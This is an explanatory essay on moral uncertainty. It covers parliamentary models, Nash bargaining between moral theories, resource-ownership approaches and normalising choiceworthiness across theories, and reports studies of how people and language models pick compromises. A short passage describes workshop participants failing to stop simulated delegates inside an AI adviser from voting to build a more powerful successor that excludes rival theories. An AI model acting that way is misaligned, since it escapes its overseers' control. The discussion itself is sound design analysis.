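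The argument about options above the line is also weaker than it looks. In the original Diagnosis case, both sides prefer asking to the lottery if the credence in the honesty theory is between 0.4 and 0.7, a range almost as wide as the one in which MEC selects asking when the two scales are equal. For a compromise that scores (7, 7), both ranges run from 0.3 to 0.7. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the same range for an option with these proportions under a bargaining rule that measures gains from each theory's worst score. The parliament's advantage in these cases is that its range stays the same whatever the exchange rate between the theories.

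### The rival approaches as voting rules

Newberry and Ord also treat the parliament as a framework for comparing other approaches, which they recast as parliaments with different rules.

| Approach | Parliamentary rule |
| --- | --- |
| My Favourite Theory | The party with the most delegates decides everything. |
| My Favourite Option | Each delegate approves every option her theory permits, and the option with the most approvals wins (approval voting). |
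| MEC | Each delegate gives every option a score, and the highest total wins (range voting). |

Under the second and third rules, delegates can't make deals or vote strategically. With 100 delegates, the number of approvals an option gets is 100 times the probability that it is permissible, and its range-voting total is 100 times its expected choiceworthiness. In the Diagnosis case, asking therefore wins the range vote with 660 points, against 600 for telling and 400 for silence.

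In a parliament that votes, comparisons between theories become rules about how delegates may score options. Delegates could score honestly on a common scale, or each could have to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1. If a welfare point were worth three honesty points, the welfare delegates could give scores up to 30, and silence would beat asking by 1,200 points to 1,140.

The recasting also shows how much MEC depends on honest ballots. If the 60 honesty delegates gave telling 10 points and everything else 0, telling would get 600 points, while asking could get at most 400, with 10 from every welfare delegate. Heitzig and Simmons likewise classify range voting as majoritarian when voters are strategic. In voting terms, My Favourite Theory has trouble with split theories because its result depends on how one groups delegates into parties. Newberry and Ord's parliament avoids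 this problem because its delegates vote as individuals.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that the parliament might seem to add little if every approach is a kind of parliament. But they think the common framework makes the approaches easier to compare and lets philosophers draw on results from political theory. They have not shown that every plausible approach fits the framework, or which exact rules would reproduce each one.

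### Unfinished rules and deceived delegates

Bostrom called the model imprecise in a follow-up comment. He and Ord had not specified how to set the agenda or exactly which bargaining tactics to forbid. Real parliaments have no standard design to copy, and Newberry and Ord concede that a full specification may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They reply that this is a challenge rather than a decisive objection, and that people may still find it easier to imagine a debate among delegates than to calculate expected choiceworthiness. That may be true, but relying on imagination is risky. In Kira's Dinner, it is easy to picture the delegates compromising on the curry without asking why the human-welfare delegates would vote for it.

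Another objection is that the procedure works only if the delegates wrongly believe that a lottery decides the outcome. In a real parliament, they would soon notice that no lottery took place. Newberry and Ord reply that the delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they never find out.

This answers the worry that the deception would fail. But votes that make sense in a lottery can have bad results under a plurality count, as a commenter called Harras pointed out in reply to Bostrom's post. Suppose that four theories, with 19 delegates each, have different favourites. Each theory scores its own favourite at 10, the other three at 9 and a fifth option, X, at 0. The remaining 24 delegates want only X. The 76 delegates think X has a 24% chance however they divide their votes, so they see no need to unite behind one option. Three of the four groups would even lose slightly by uniting,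 because they would give up the chance of getting their own favourites. X then wins with 24 votes to 19, although it is terrible according to theories with a combined credence of 0.76.

Participants in the 2014 discussion proposed several repairs. The parliament could vote on only two options at a time, or use approval voting. It could also eliminate one option per round, with delegates who forget earlier rounds and believe each time that a lottery will follow. Any of the four favourites would beat X by 76 to 24 in a final round. These repairs handle Harras's case, but they change the rule under which the delegates bargain, so the earlier results about compromise would need rechecking.

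The hidden plurality count can also impose an outcome that one side would have refused. Suppose the credence in the honesty theory is 0.8, so the lottery in the Diagnosis case gives (8, 2). The two sides could agree on 60 votes for asking and 40 for telling, expecting (8.2, 3.6). The parliament then recommends asking, and the honesty side gets 7, less than the 8 it expected from the lottery. If they had instead agreed on 40 votes for asking and 60 for telling, expecting (8.8, 2.4), telling would have won. Both sides prefer either deal to the lottery, and Newberry and Ord's rules don't determine which one they would choose.

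### Threats and strategic voting

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that the delegates must not negotiate quite like real agents, because real agents can make threats. Suppose the daughter could falsely tell her father that he has only days to live, which scores −20 on both theories. The welfare delegates threaten to cast their 40 votes for this lie unless the honesty delegates vote for silence. The delegates believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which lets a minority bargain but also makes this threat work. If the honesty delegates refuse, they expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If they give in, they get 0. Under an open plurality vote, they could ignore the threat because their 60 votes would win.

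Bostrom replied by stipulating that delegates do not blackmail each other, though he had not fully specified what that rules out. Fixing what happens without a deal is one way to make the ban more precise. Participants in the 2014 discussion thought the natural default was a lottery among the theories' top options, weighted by credence. If delegates who reject a deal must vote for their own theory's favourite, the welfare delegates can threaten only to vote for silence, and the honesty side can still expect 6.

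Delegates might also misreport their preferences. Most voting systems give voters some incentive to do so, according to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Newberry and Ord cite. For instance, the welfare delegates could claim that asking is worth only 3.5 to them, less than the 4 they expect from the lottery. To win them over, the honesty delegates might agree to 92 votes for asking and 8 for silence. The welfare side's true expected score would rise from 6 to 6.32, while the honesty side's would fall from 7 to 6.44. This bluff wouldn't change the recommendation, because asking still has the most votes, but in a closer case it could.

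Newberry and Ord again avoid the problem by stipulating that the delegates don't know about such opportunities. A participant in the 2014 discussion suggested instead requiring delegates to reveal their true preferences. Either stipulation is harmless in a thought experiment, but it becomes a design requirement if an AI simulates the delegates, as *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) proposes.

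Some participants had already considered such an AI at two workshops in Boston, where they tried and failed to find a way to stop the delegates of some theories from voting to build a more powerful successor that left the other theories out. Belief in the lottery helps a little, because delegates who don't know which proposals will come up have a reason to agree in advance to reject all proposals to exclude other theories. But delegates who expect to get the first chance to exclude their opponents might refuse to agree.

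Another participant doubted that clever and unpredictable delegates would bring the parliament closer to the right answer, and proposed giving them no intelligence and using a fixed algorithm to decide which deals they accept. The Nash bargaining solution is a standard candidate from bargaining theory for such a rule.

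## The case for bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt keep the parliament's bargaining and drop the vote. Each theory has one bargainer instead of a bloc of delegates, and a formula determines which agreement the bargainers reach. The formula is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. For every option x, including lotteries between options, the adviser calculates

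N(x) = Π (u_i(x) − d_i)^p_i

where Π means multiplying together the terms for all the theories. In each term, u_i(x) is the expected choiceworthiness of x on theory i, p_i is the credence in theory i, and d_i is theory i's score at the disagreement point, the outcome if the bargaining fails. The adviser considers only options that give every theory at least d_i, and recommends the one with the highest N(x).

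Nash's own formula has no exponents, so it treats all bargainers alike. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list four conditions that only his formula satisfies:

- Rescaling a bargainer's scores does not change the agreement.
- No other option is better for one bargainer and at least as good for the rest.
- Bargainers with the same scores and the same disagreement point do equally well.
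- Removing an option that the bargainers would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use a weighted variant, which gives up equal treatment so that theories with more credence have more influence.

The condition about rescaling matters most here, because it removes the need for an exchange rate between theories. Multiplying every welfare score in the Diagnosis case by 100 also multiplies the welfare theory's disagreement score and its gain from every option by 100. N(x) is then 100^0.4, or about 6.3, times as large for every option, so the ranking of options stays the same. Under MEC, the same change would switch the recommendation from asking to silence. Adding a constant to a theory's scores doesn't affect N(x) either, because the constant cancels in u_i(x) − d_i.

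Splitting a theory into two identical ones also doesn't change the result. If the honesty theory becomes two theories with credence 0.3 each, its gain enters the product twice with an exponent of 0.3, which is the same as once with an exponent of 0.6.

### The Diagnosis case with lotteries

Suppose that if the two theories fail to agree, the result is the credence-weighted lottery between telling and silence, so the disagreement point is (6, 4). The best agreement turns out to be a mixture of asking and telling. If q is the chance of asking and 1 − q the chance of telling, the honesty theory expects 10 − 3q and the welfare theory expects 6q, so

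N = (4 − 3q)^0.6 × (6q − 4)^0.4

which is highest when q = 14/15.

| Agreement | Expected scores | Gains over (6, 4) | N |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for certain | (7, 6) | (1, 2) | 1.32 |
| 14/15 ask, 1/15 tell | (7.2, 5.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.35 |
| 4/5 ask, 1/5 tell | (7.6, 4.8) | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.21 |

The 14/15 comes from how the formula divides the gains. Moving from telling towards asking means the honesty theory loses one point for every two that the welfare theory gains. At that rate, every agreement in the table is worth two honesty points more than the lottery. The formula gives 60% of this surplus, or 1.2 honesty points, to the honesty theory. The welfare theory gets the other 40%, which is 0.8 honesty points, or 1.6 welfare points. The rate comes from the trade-off between the available options, so the adviser never has to judge whether a point of honesty matters as much as a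 point of welfare.

Newberry and Ord's rules left open which of several acceptable deals the delegates would choose, and this formula picks one. But an adviser that followed the formula literally would have to randomise, and it would advise about one daughter in fifteen to tell her father everything.

If the disagreement point is (0, 0) instead, the solution is to ask him outright, which has an N of 7^0.6 × 6^0.4, or 6.58. The 14/15 mixture has an N of 6.51, and telling or silence alone has an N of 0.

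### What happens if the theories don't agree?

When people bargain, there is usually a fact about what will happen if they fail to agree. A buyer who walks away keeps her money. Moral theories can't walk away, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that talk of their bargaining is only a metaphor. They therefore treat the disagreement point as something to choose so that the method gives good verdicts, and consider several candidates:

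- a lottery in which each theory's favourite option has a chance equal to the credence in that theory, which gives (6, 4) in the Diagnosis case;
- the worst score each theory could receive, which gives (0, 0);
- a fixed default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice of disagreement point can decide the case. If doing nothing means saying nothing to the father, the disagreement point is (0, 10). The welfare theory already has its best possible score there, and every alternative would lower that score, so silence is the only eligible agreement, even though the theory has a credence of just 0.4. In bargaining generally, a party with little to gain from an agreement is in a strong position.

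Using each theory's worst score has a different problem, which one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples brings out. Abdullah runs a grant programme and is unsure whether to count the welfare of all species or only that of humans. He has four applications:

| Application | All species count | Only humans count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
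| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals to study migraine | −50 | 0 |

The rat experiment is not the best option under either theory, so Abdullah should presumably decide as if nobody had proposed it. Suppose his credences are equal. Without the experiment, the worst scores are (10, 0), and the bargaining solution is to eradicate the disease. With the experiment, the worst scores are (−50, 0). Cash transfers then have gains of 60 and 10, which multiply to 600, while eradicating the disease has gains of 65 and 9, which multiply to 585. Abdullah would therefore switch to cash transfers only because someone had proposed the experiment.

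Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking the worst scores only among options on the Pareto frontier, which are those that can't be improved on for one theory without making things worse for another. The rat experiment doesn't affect the lottery between favourites either, but that lottery is not well defined if a theory has two equally good favourites that the other theories disagree about.

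None of these disagreement points works for a theory on which all options are equally good. No option is a gain on such a theory, so its term in the product is 0 and N is 0 for every option. Greaves notes that the method therefore gives almost no guidance whenever someone has any credence in such a theory. An adviser could leave these theories out, but that would be an extra rule.

Critics of MEC say that nothing determines the right exchange rate between theories. Bargaining avoids that problem, but it needs a disagreement point, and nothing about the theories themselves seems to determine that either.

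### One decision or several?

When there are only two options and the theories disagree about them, the formula ignores the stakes. If the daughter could only tell her father or keep quiet, the solution would be a 60% chance of telling and a 40% chance of silence, whether the disagreement point was (6, 4) or (0, 0). In Greaves's meat-eating example, the solution would be a lottery with a 90% chance of eating meat, however serious the wrong might be.

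Stakes do matter when there are several decisions to make. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a fixed budget either to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one person and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours giving to the homeless. The scores below list utilitarianism first.

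| | Kill one | Let two die |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny bargains over each decision separately, she should flip a fair coin for each, and the expected score is 0 under both theories. If she bargains over both together, taking each theory's worst score as the disagreement point, she should let the two die and fund the work on extinction, which scores 9 under each theory. She then follows each theory on the decision that matters more under that theory.

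This is a good result for the combined decision, but it means the recommendation depends on how Jenny groups her choices. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Ideally she would consider every decision she will ever face together, but nobody can do that, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. MEC has no direct equivalent as long as every theory treats the decisions as separate moral issues, because the best combination is then the best choice in each.

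Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that there is a principled place to stop. A theory of moral uncertainty is for people trying to decide what to do, so the options should be the plans a person can decide on now. Jenny can decide on any of the four combinations, so she should bargain over both choices together. Nobody can now decide on a complete plan for the rest of their life, which rules out the largest grouping. The reply depends on what it means to be able to decide on something, which they leave open. It also seems to imply that two people with the same credences and choices could get different advice because one of them can plan further ahead.

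### Why bargaining is not a version of MEC

Maximising N(x) is the same as maximising the sum of p_i × log(u_i(x) − d_i), as long as every theory gains something. This looks like MEC, except that it takes the logarithm of each theory's gain, so each extra point counts for less than the one before. The formula therefore avoids options that give any theory a very small gain.

Nash bargaining is cautious only about differences between theories. In one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, a person has equal credence in two theories and thinks two states of the world are equally likely. One act scores (2, 1) in the first state and (1, 2) in the second, so its expected value is 1.5 on both theories. Another act scores (2, 1) in either state. With equal scales, MEC ranks the two acts equally. With a disagreement point of (0, 0), the Nash formula ranks the first act higher, with an N of 1.5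 compared with 1.41 for the second.

This caution might seem to explain why many donors want to divide their money between causes. Suppose James is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare, and each extra pound does as much good as the last. Under MEC, he should give everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Under the bargaining formula, he should divide the money in proportion to his credences if the disagreement point is each theory's worst score.

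But the formula ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin and giving James's whole budget to the winner just as highly, because each theory's expected score is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would accept the coin toss instead. Greaves adds that people also want to hedge when they are unsure of the facts, which bargaining between moral theories doesn't accommodate. They conclude that MEC handles the case better. MEC can also recommend a split if extra donations do less and less good, and otherwise James should give everything to one cause after all.

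The coin toss also shows that bargaining is not equivalent to MEC. In the Diagnosis case, with a disagreement point of (0, 0), telling and silence both have an N of 0, so the formula rates them equally. Expected utility theory's Independence axiom implies that swapping one prize in a lottery for an equally good one makes no difference, so a lottery between telling and silence should be exactly as good as telling for certain. But a 60–40 lottery between them has an N of about 5.1.

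No version of MEC can rank the lottery above both of its prizes, because a lottery's expected choiceworthiness is a weighted average of theirs. So no exchange rate makes MEC always give the same results as bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not count this as an objection to bargaining in itself, since any rule that really differs from MEC must violate at least one axiom of expected utility theory.

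In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of MEC, in which each theory's scores are first rescaled to have the same spread. That version also avoids judging directly how much each theory's points are worth. The problem of small worlds and the odd form of caution counted against bargaining. The best argument for bargaining was that it is somewhat less prone to letting a theory with very low credence determine the decision. In the version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024, they instead called it an open question which approach is better.

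### Theories that own a share of the resources

Other philosophers have tried to give the disagreement point a clearer basis by treating theories as owners of resources. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores an approach that gives an agent for each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to her credence in that theory, and then has the agents bargain. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd considers an investment banker who plans to donate most of her earnings and has 60% credence in a theory that ranks global health charities far above the alternatives. On a proportional view, 60% of her donations should go to global health.

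Kaczmarek and colleagues develop this idea into Moral Marketplace Theory. Each theory owns its share and can spend it freely, and two theories trade only if both benefit. The disagreement point is the outcome when each theory spends its own share without trading.

Their main example is Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills for children is worth five times as much as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory on which the reverse is true. Suppose she has $100,000. No trade would be better according to both theories, so $60,000 goes to deworming and $40,000 to soup kitchens.

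Under MEC, all the money would go to deworming. If each 1% of the money is worth 5 points when spent on the charity a theory prefers and 1 point when spent on the other, giving everything to deworming has an expected choiceworthiness of 340, compared with 308 for the proportional split and 260 for giving everything to soup kitchens.

Trade matters when the theories would otherwise cancel each other out. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people wrongs them. If each theory spent its half, one half would fund a fertility programme and the other a contraception programme, and the two would undo each other's work. Both theories also see some value in bed nets against malaria. Let f, c and m be the shares of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues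 score the results as

- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a deal, both theories get 0. If Jane spends everything on bed nets, both get 3, and this is the Nash solution.

The bargain is more complicated when the credences are unequal. With 70% credence, total utilitarianism would get 4 by spending its own share, so it would not accept putting everything into bed nets. The formula would then give about 34% of the money to fertility and 66% to bed nets.

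Ownership offers a reason for the disagreement point, but the approach assumes the proportional shares rather than establishing them through bargaining. Kaczmarek and colleagues support this assumption mainly by appealing to intuitions about cases like Jane's. They also point to the philanthropists Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose plans to give away billions of dollars seem to follow a similar principle. Someone who thinks Jane should fund whichever charity does the most expected good has little reason to accept the proportional shares.

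Many moral choices also involve nothing that can be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the credence in it. Before the draw, the theories can agree on what the winner will do. In one example, 10 giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another, and water is about to flood both. A bystander can block either shaft, which saves all the animals in it but drowns those in the other, or do nothing, which saves some of each. She splits her credence equally between a theory that counts all the animals the same and one that counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe.

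On the equal view, saving the giraffes scores 10, saving the canaries 20 and doing nothing 16. On the unequal view, the scores are 10, 5 and 8. The lottery between the two theories' top-scoring options is worth 15 on the equal view and 7.5 on the unequal view, so doing nothing is better than the lottery on both views. Under MEC, saving the canaries would be the best option if a giraffe's life had the same value on both views, because the expected scores would be 12.5 for saving the canaries, 12 for doing nothing and 10 for saving the giraffes.

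If the theories can't agree, the choice is made by lottery. Suppose someone could push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two strangers, and has 10% credence in a theory on which she should. If the lottery is actually run, there is a 10% chance that she pushes him. One of the three authors finds this plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer an alternative in which the theories bargain as if the lottery were real, but she then takes the option it would most likely select, which here is not to push.

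This alternative resembles Newberry and Ord's hidden plurality count and has the same problem that Harras found. In his example, any deal that is better than the lottery by one theory's standards is worse by another's, so option X is still the most likely and wins, although it is terrible according to theories with a combined credence of 0.76.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also use Nash's formula without the exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt include them, but Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for their purposes. In the Diagnosis case, asking outright is then the solution when the disagreement point is (6, 4). But leaving out the exponents again makes the solution somewhat sensitive to how one divides up the theories. If two honesty theories with credence 0.3 each bargain separately, their gain counts twice, and the solution shifts to an 8/9 chance of asking and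 a 1/9 chance of telling.

### Which compromise do people choose?

Most of these arguments rest on philosophers' intuitions about particular cases. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked members of the public to choose between compromises with a higher sum of benefits and compromises with a higher Nash product. Their experiments concern groups of people with conflicting interests rather than one person's credences in different moral theories, although the arithmetic is the same.

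Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. The proposals would reduce waiting times, travel times or the cost of a medical visit, or increase the number of years people lived. Participants chose the "best compromise". In one scenario, the proposals would reduce the cost of a visit as follows:

| Proposal | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
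| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two, and the product favours proposal three.

Moore and colleagues assigned 102 participants to each of four conditions. One group saw a chart whose area represented the sum, another saw a three-dimensional chart whose volume represented the product, a third saw both charts, and a fourth saw only the numbers. For the main set of scenarios, each condition produced 216 responses to cases where the sum and product rules disagreed and 132 to cases where they agreed. Random guessing would match a given rule 33% of the time.

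| Visual aid | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the shared option when the rules agreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area chart | 76% | 12% | 73% |
| Volume chart | 67% | 18% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 76% |
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 42% |

The charts do not seem to have pushed people towards the product, since it did best with the chart that depicted the sum. But when both rules favoured the same option, people who saw only numbers chose it just 42% of the time, which suggests that many found the task hard. Participants also preferred the product to a rule that maximises the benefit to the worst-off group, and to a sum with a penalty for inequality, at every penalty size where the product and that sum disagreed.

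The experiment supports bargaining between theories only indirectly. The groups were equally large, so it didn't test exponents that reflect unequal credences. The participants were all adults in the United States, and none could choose a lottery. The present situation was also an obvious baseline that every proposal improved on, whereas moral theories have no agreed disagreement point.

The choice of rule may also matter less often than the experiment suggests. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset that lists weighted values for and against everyday acts. The rules disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 cases (about 1.5%), compared with about 17% in the team's own scenarios with randomly chosen benefits.

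Moore and colleagues then gave the scenarios to language models, replacing the charts with written descriptions of the calculations. A June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 performed best. It favoured the Nash product even more strongly than people did when the rules disagreed, but its answers were less like people's when the rules agreed. In the main set of scenarios, it chose the shared option more often than chance only when given the description of the Nash product, though it beat chance in every condition when the benefits were random. Claude 3 performed similarly, while smaller and older models were closer to guessing. Newer models have long since replaced all of those tested.

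Later evidence conflicts with GPT-4's results. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports tests in which models divided goods, and sometimes money, between people. Every model defaulted to maximising total welfare, whether the prompt asked for a solution "acceptable by all" or for the "most desirable" allocation. Asking for fairness changed the allocations significantly, but they still seldom matched what people preferred. Dividing goods is a different task from choosing between three ready-made proposals, which may explain some of the conflict. These tests also predate the current models, so a developer who wants an adviser to follow a particular bargaining rule would need to test for it directly.

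## Can choiceworthiness be compared across theories?

Suppose the adviser in the Diagnosis case multiplies every welfare score by a positive number k. On an interval scale, the new scores represent the welfare theory just as well as the old ones. But the expected choiceworthiness, in honesty points, is now 6 for telling him everything, 4.2 + 2.4k for asking him and 4k for saying nothing. MEC recommends telling him everything when k is below 0.75, asking him when k is between 0.75 and 2.625, and saying nothing when k is above 2.625.

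Neither theory contains a value for k, the size of one theory's unit relative to the other's, because a theory's interval scale fixes only how its own gaps compare with one another.

MacAskill and colleagues divide the problem of intertheoretic comparison into two questions. The first is whether differences in choiceworthiness under one theory ever stand in some proportion to differences under another, and what would make that true. The second is what a person should do when there is no such proportion, which some philosophers think is nearly always the case.

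### Why comparisons might be impossible

Edward Gracely, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman hold that choiceworthiness is never comparable across theories, and John Broome holds that it almost never is. Ittay Nissan-Rozen gives the most general argument for this view. If a moral theory only ranks options and gambles, its unit is a convention chosen by whoever assigns the numbers, so there is no answer to whether a point of welfare is larger than a point of honesty.

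Other arguments start from particular pairs of theories. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more if the person who receives it is worse off. Compared with utilitarians, they could be giving extra weight to the worse off or taking weight away from the better off. Both descriptions fit the same ranking of options, and nothing seems to favour one over the other.

One way to compare two theories is to find a judgment they share. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism, for example, both imply that saving two people in identical situations is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one such person might serve as a common unit. Jacob Ross and Andrew Sepielli each suggested a similar approach, but MacAskill and colleagues show that it gives contradictory answers. Suppose a utilitarian values a life at its length in years and a prioritarian values it at the square root of its length.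 Extending a life from 16 to 25 years is worth 9 to the utilitarian and 1 to the prioritarian. Treating these values as equal makes one prioritarian unit equal to 9 utilitarian units. But extending a life from 64 to 73 years is worth 9 to the utilitarian and about 0.54 to the prioritarian, which makes one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian units. Sepielli later withdrew his proposal.

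Even a natural comparison can produce results that look absurd. Brian Hedden considers a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If a unit of average happiness counts the same as a unit of total happiness, the gain under total utilitarianism is 12 billion times the loss under average utilitarianism. MEC then recommends the policy to anyone who is less than 99.9999999916% confident in average utilitarianism. Using a different exchange rate only changes the population size at which one theory starts to dominate the other.

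### Why some comparisons seem to exist

In other cases the comparison looks easy. Two utilitarians might agree about everything that affects humans but disagree about whether animals count. It would be odd to deny that saving a human life matters equally on both views. Tarsney builds on such cases to argue that theories which share strong enough principles can often be compared precisely. He doesn't try to find one method for every pair of theories.

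People also compare moral views in ordinary conversation. They might say that Laura used to think stealing from big corporations was only mildly wrong and now thinks it is outrageous. A sceptic could answer that this only means stealing has moved down Laura's ranking of acts. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rankings alone would not explain why it seems reasonable to avoid factory-farmed chicken because of a minority credence that animals have rights. This reply will not persuade someone who rejects that kind of hedging. Still, the cases show that the argument from arbitrary units depends on the premise that a theory is only a ranking, and that premise is open to doubt.

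Tarsney has also proposed a broader account, in which the shared element is a category of reasons. If one theory values pleasure and beauty, and another values beauty and knowledge, then by default beauty matters equally on both. A person could, however, hold three theories that do not fit together:

- On the first, a unit of pleasure is worth one unit of knowledge.
- On the second, a unit of knowledge is worth one unit of beauty.
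- On the third, a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure.

If each good has the same value wherever it appears, one unit of pleasure is worth two. Tarsney answers that anyone who thinks a good matters more on one theory than on another needs some further belief to explain why. MacAskill and colleagues object that this assumes people should have beliefs about how theories compare, which the sceptic denies.

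Their own account puts all theories on a universal scale, an idea they borrow from a debate about mass. If there could be two worlds with the same mass ratios between all objects, but with everything twice as heavy in one of them, then mass would have to be more than a set of ratios. They think the same is true of choiceworthiness, because two theories can agree on every ranking and every ratio and still differ in how much is at stake.

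Their example is Sophie, who used to think her family's welfare mattered more than strangers' and now thinks everyone's matters equally. She might have concluded that family ties add no value, so her family matters less than she thought, or that she should treat everyone as family, so strangers matter more than she thought. Both conclusions rank all options in the same order. But disappointment would fit the first, while a new sense of connection would fit the second. MEC would also give the second more influence against a rival theory.

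A universal scale would explain what makes a comparison true, but it wouldn't show which comparisons are true. To judge which are true, MacAskill and colleagues rely on the usual methods of ethics, such as intuitions about cases. The welfare theory in the Diagnosis case becomes a family of theories with different values of k, and the adviser divides its credence among them.

The result of that step depends on how the adviser expresses the ratio. Suppose it thinks k is equally likely to be 0.5 or 5. The average is 2.75, so MEC recommends saying nothing. But the adviser could equally well say that an honesty point is worth either 2 or 0.2 welfare points. The average is then 1.1, which corresponds to a k of about 0.91, so MEC recommends asking him. A universal scale would remove the conflict only if the adviser had credences about where both theories lie on that scale, not just about the ratio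 between them.

Ross instead proposes finding k from what a person should do under uncertainty. If asking is the right advice in the Diagnosis case, k must lie between 0.75 and 2.625. MacAskill and colleagues think this reverses the explanation, since people judge what to do partly from their sense of how much is at stake on each theory. A developer could still use confident verdicts about some cases to narrow down k for others, as long as the two theories were already comparable.

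MacAskill and colleagues deny that swamping counts against a comparison between theories. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value. Nobody would infer from this that destroying the planet would have been less bad than it seemed. If swamping is a problem, they argue, it comes from tiny probabilities of huge stakes, and it arises under factual uncertainty too.

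### Giving every theory an equal say

When two theories are incomparable, an adviser could choose k by convention. Lockhart proposed range normalisation, which treats the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. In the Diagnosis case, both columns run from 0 to 10, so k is 1 and the adviser recommends asking.

Lockhart compared his rule to an election that counts every vote equally, however strongly the voters feel. Sepielli objected that the rule was arbitrary, because one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about the corresponding rule for people. Sepielli also pointed out that we owe fairness to people, not to theories.

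MacAskill and colleagues accept that fairness cannot show how theories actually compare, but they think a person who faces incomparable theories has reason to avoid a convention that favours one of them. If she equated average and total utilitarianism in worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism would determine almost every real decision about population, whereas average utilitarianism would determine almost all of them if she equated the two in worlds with 10^100 inhabitants.

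They reject Lockhart's rule because it ignores how a theory scores the options between the best and the worst. Suppose one theory scores five options 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10, and another scores them 0, 5, 5, 5 and 10. Both have a range of 10, but the first theory has large gaps between many more pairs of options, so it will influence more decisions. The standard deviations, which measure the typical distance from the average, are about 4.9 and 3.2. Variance normalisation rescales the scores to make the standard deviations equal.

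Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord defended this method in a 2020 paper with two mathematical arguments, which also appear in the book by MacAskill and colleagues. One argument measures a theory's influence by its distance from the nearest theory that rates all options equally, since such a theory has no influence on the decision. The honesty theory's scores can be treated as the point (10, 0, 7). The closest point with three equal coordinates is about (5.67, 5.67, 5.67), which is 7.26 away. For the welfare theory, the distance is 7.12. These distances are always proportional to the standard deviations, so equalising the distances means equalising the variances.

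The other argument adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose a person does not know how her credence will be divided among theories, and then raises her credence in one theory very slightly. Her choices should on average get a little better by that theory's standard. Theories have equal voting power if this improvement is the same for each. Measuring the improvement already requires a unit for every theory, and Cotton-Barratt proved that only variance normalisation equalises the improvement when the same units are used to measure it and to make the choice.

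Both arguments support variance over range only for someone who wants to give theories an equal say, and that aim is mistaken when the theories can really be compared. MacAskill and colleagues compare a theory on which only humans count with one on which animals count half as much as humans. A world with 100 humans scores 100 on both. Adding 800 animals leaves the first score at 100 and raises the second to 500. If the theories were rescaled to have equal ranges over these two worlds and an empty one, the world with only 100 humans would score 100 on the first theory and 20 on the second. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans mattered a fifth as much as before. MacAskill and colleagues therefore use variance normalisation only for theories that have no common scale.

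### An option that nobody chooses

For the three options in the Diagnosis case, the standard deviations are about 4.19 for honesty and 4.11 for welfare. Equalising them gives a k of about 1.02, and the adviser recommends asking. Suppose the daughter then mentions a fourth option, telling her father that he has made a full recovery. This scores −40 on honesty and 5 on welfare, so it is worse than asking on both theories.

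| | Three options | Four options |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation, honesty | 4.19 | 20.1 |
| Standard deviation, welfare | 4.11 | 3.56 |
| k | 1.02 | 5.64 |
| Tell him everything | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Ask him how much he wants to know | 6.6 | 17.7 |
| Say nothing | 4.1 | 22.6 |
| Invent a recovery | n/a | −12.7 |

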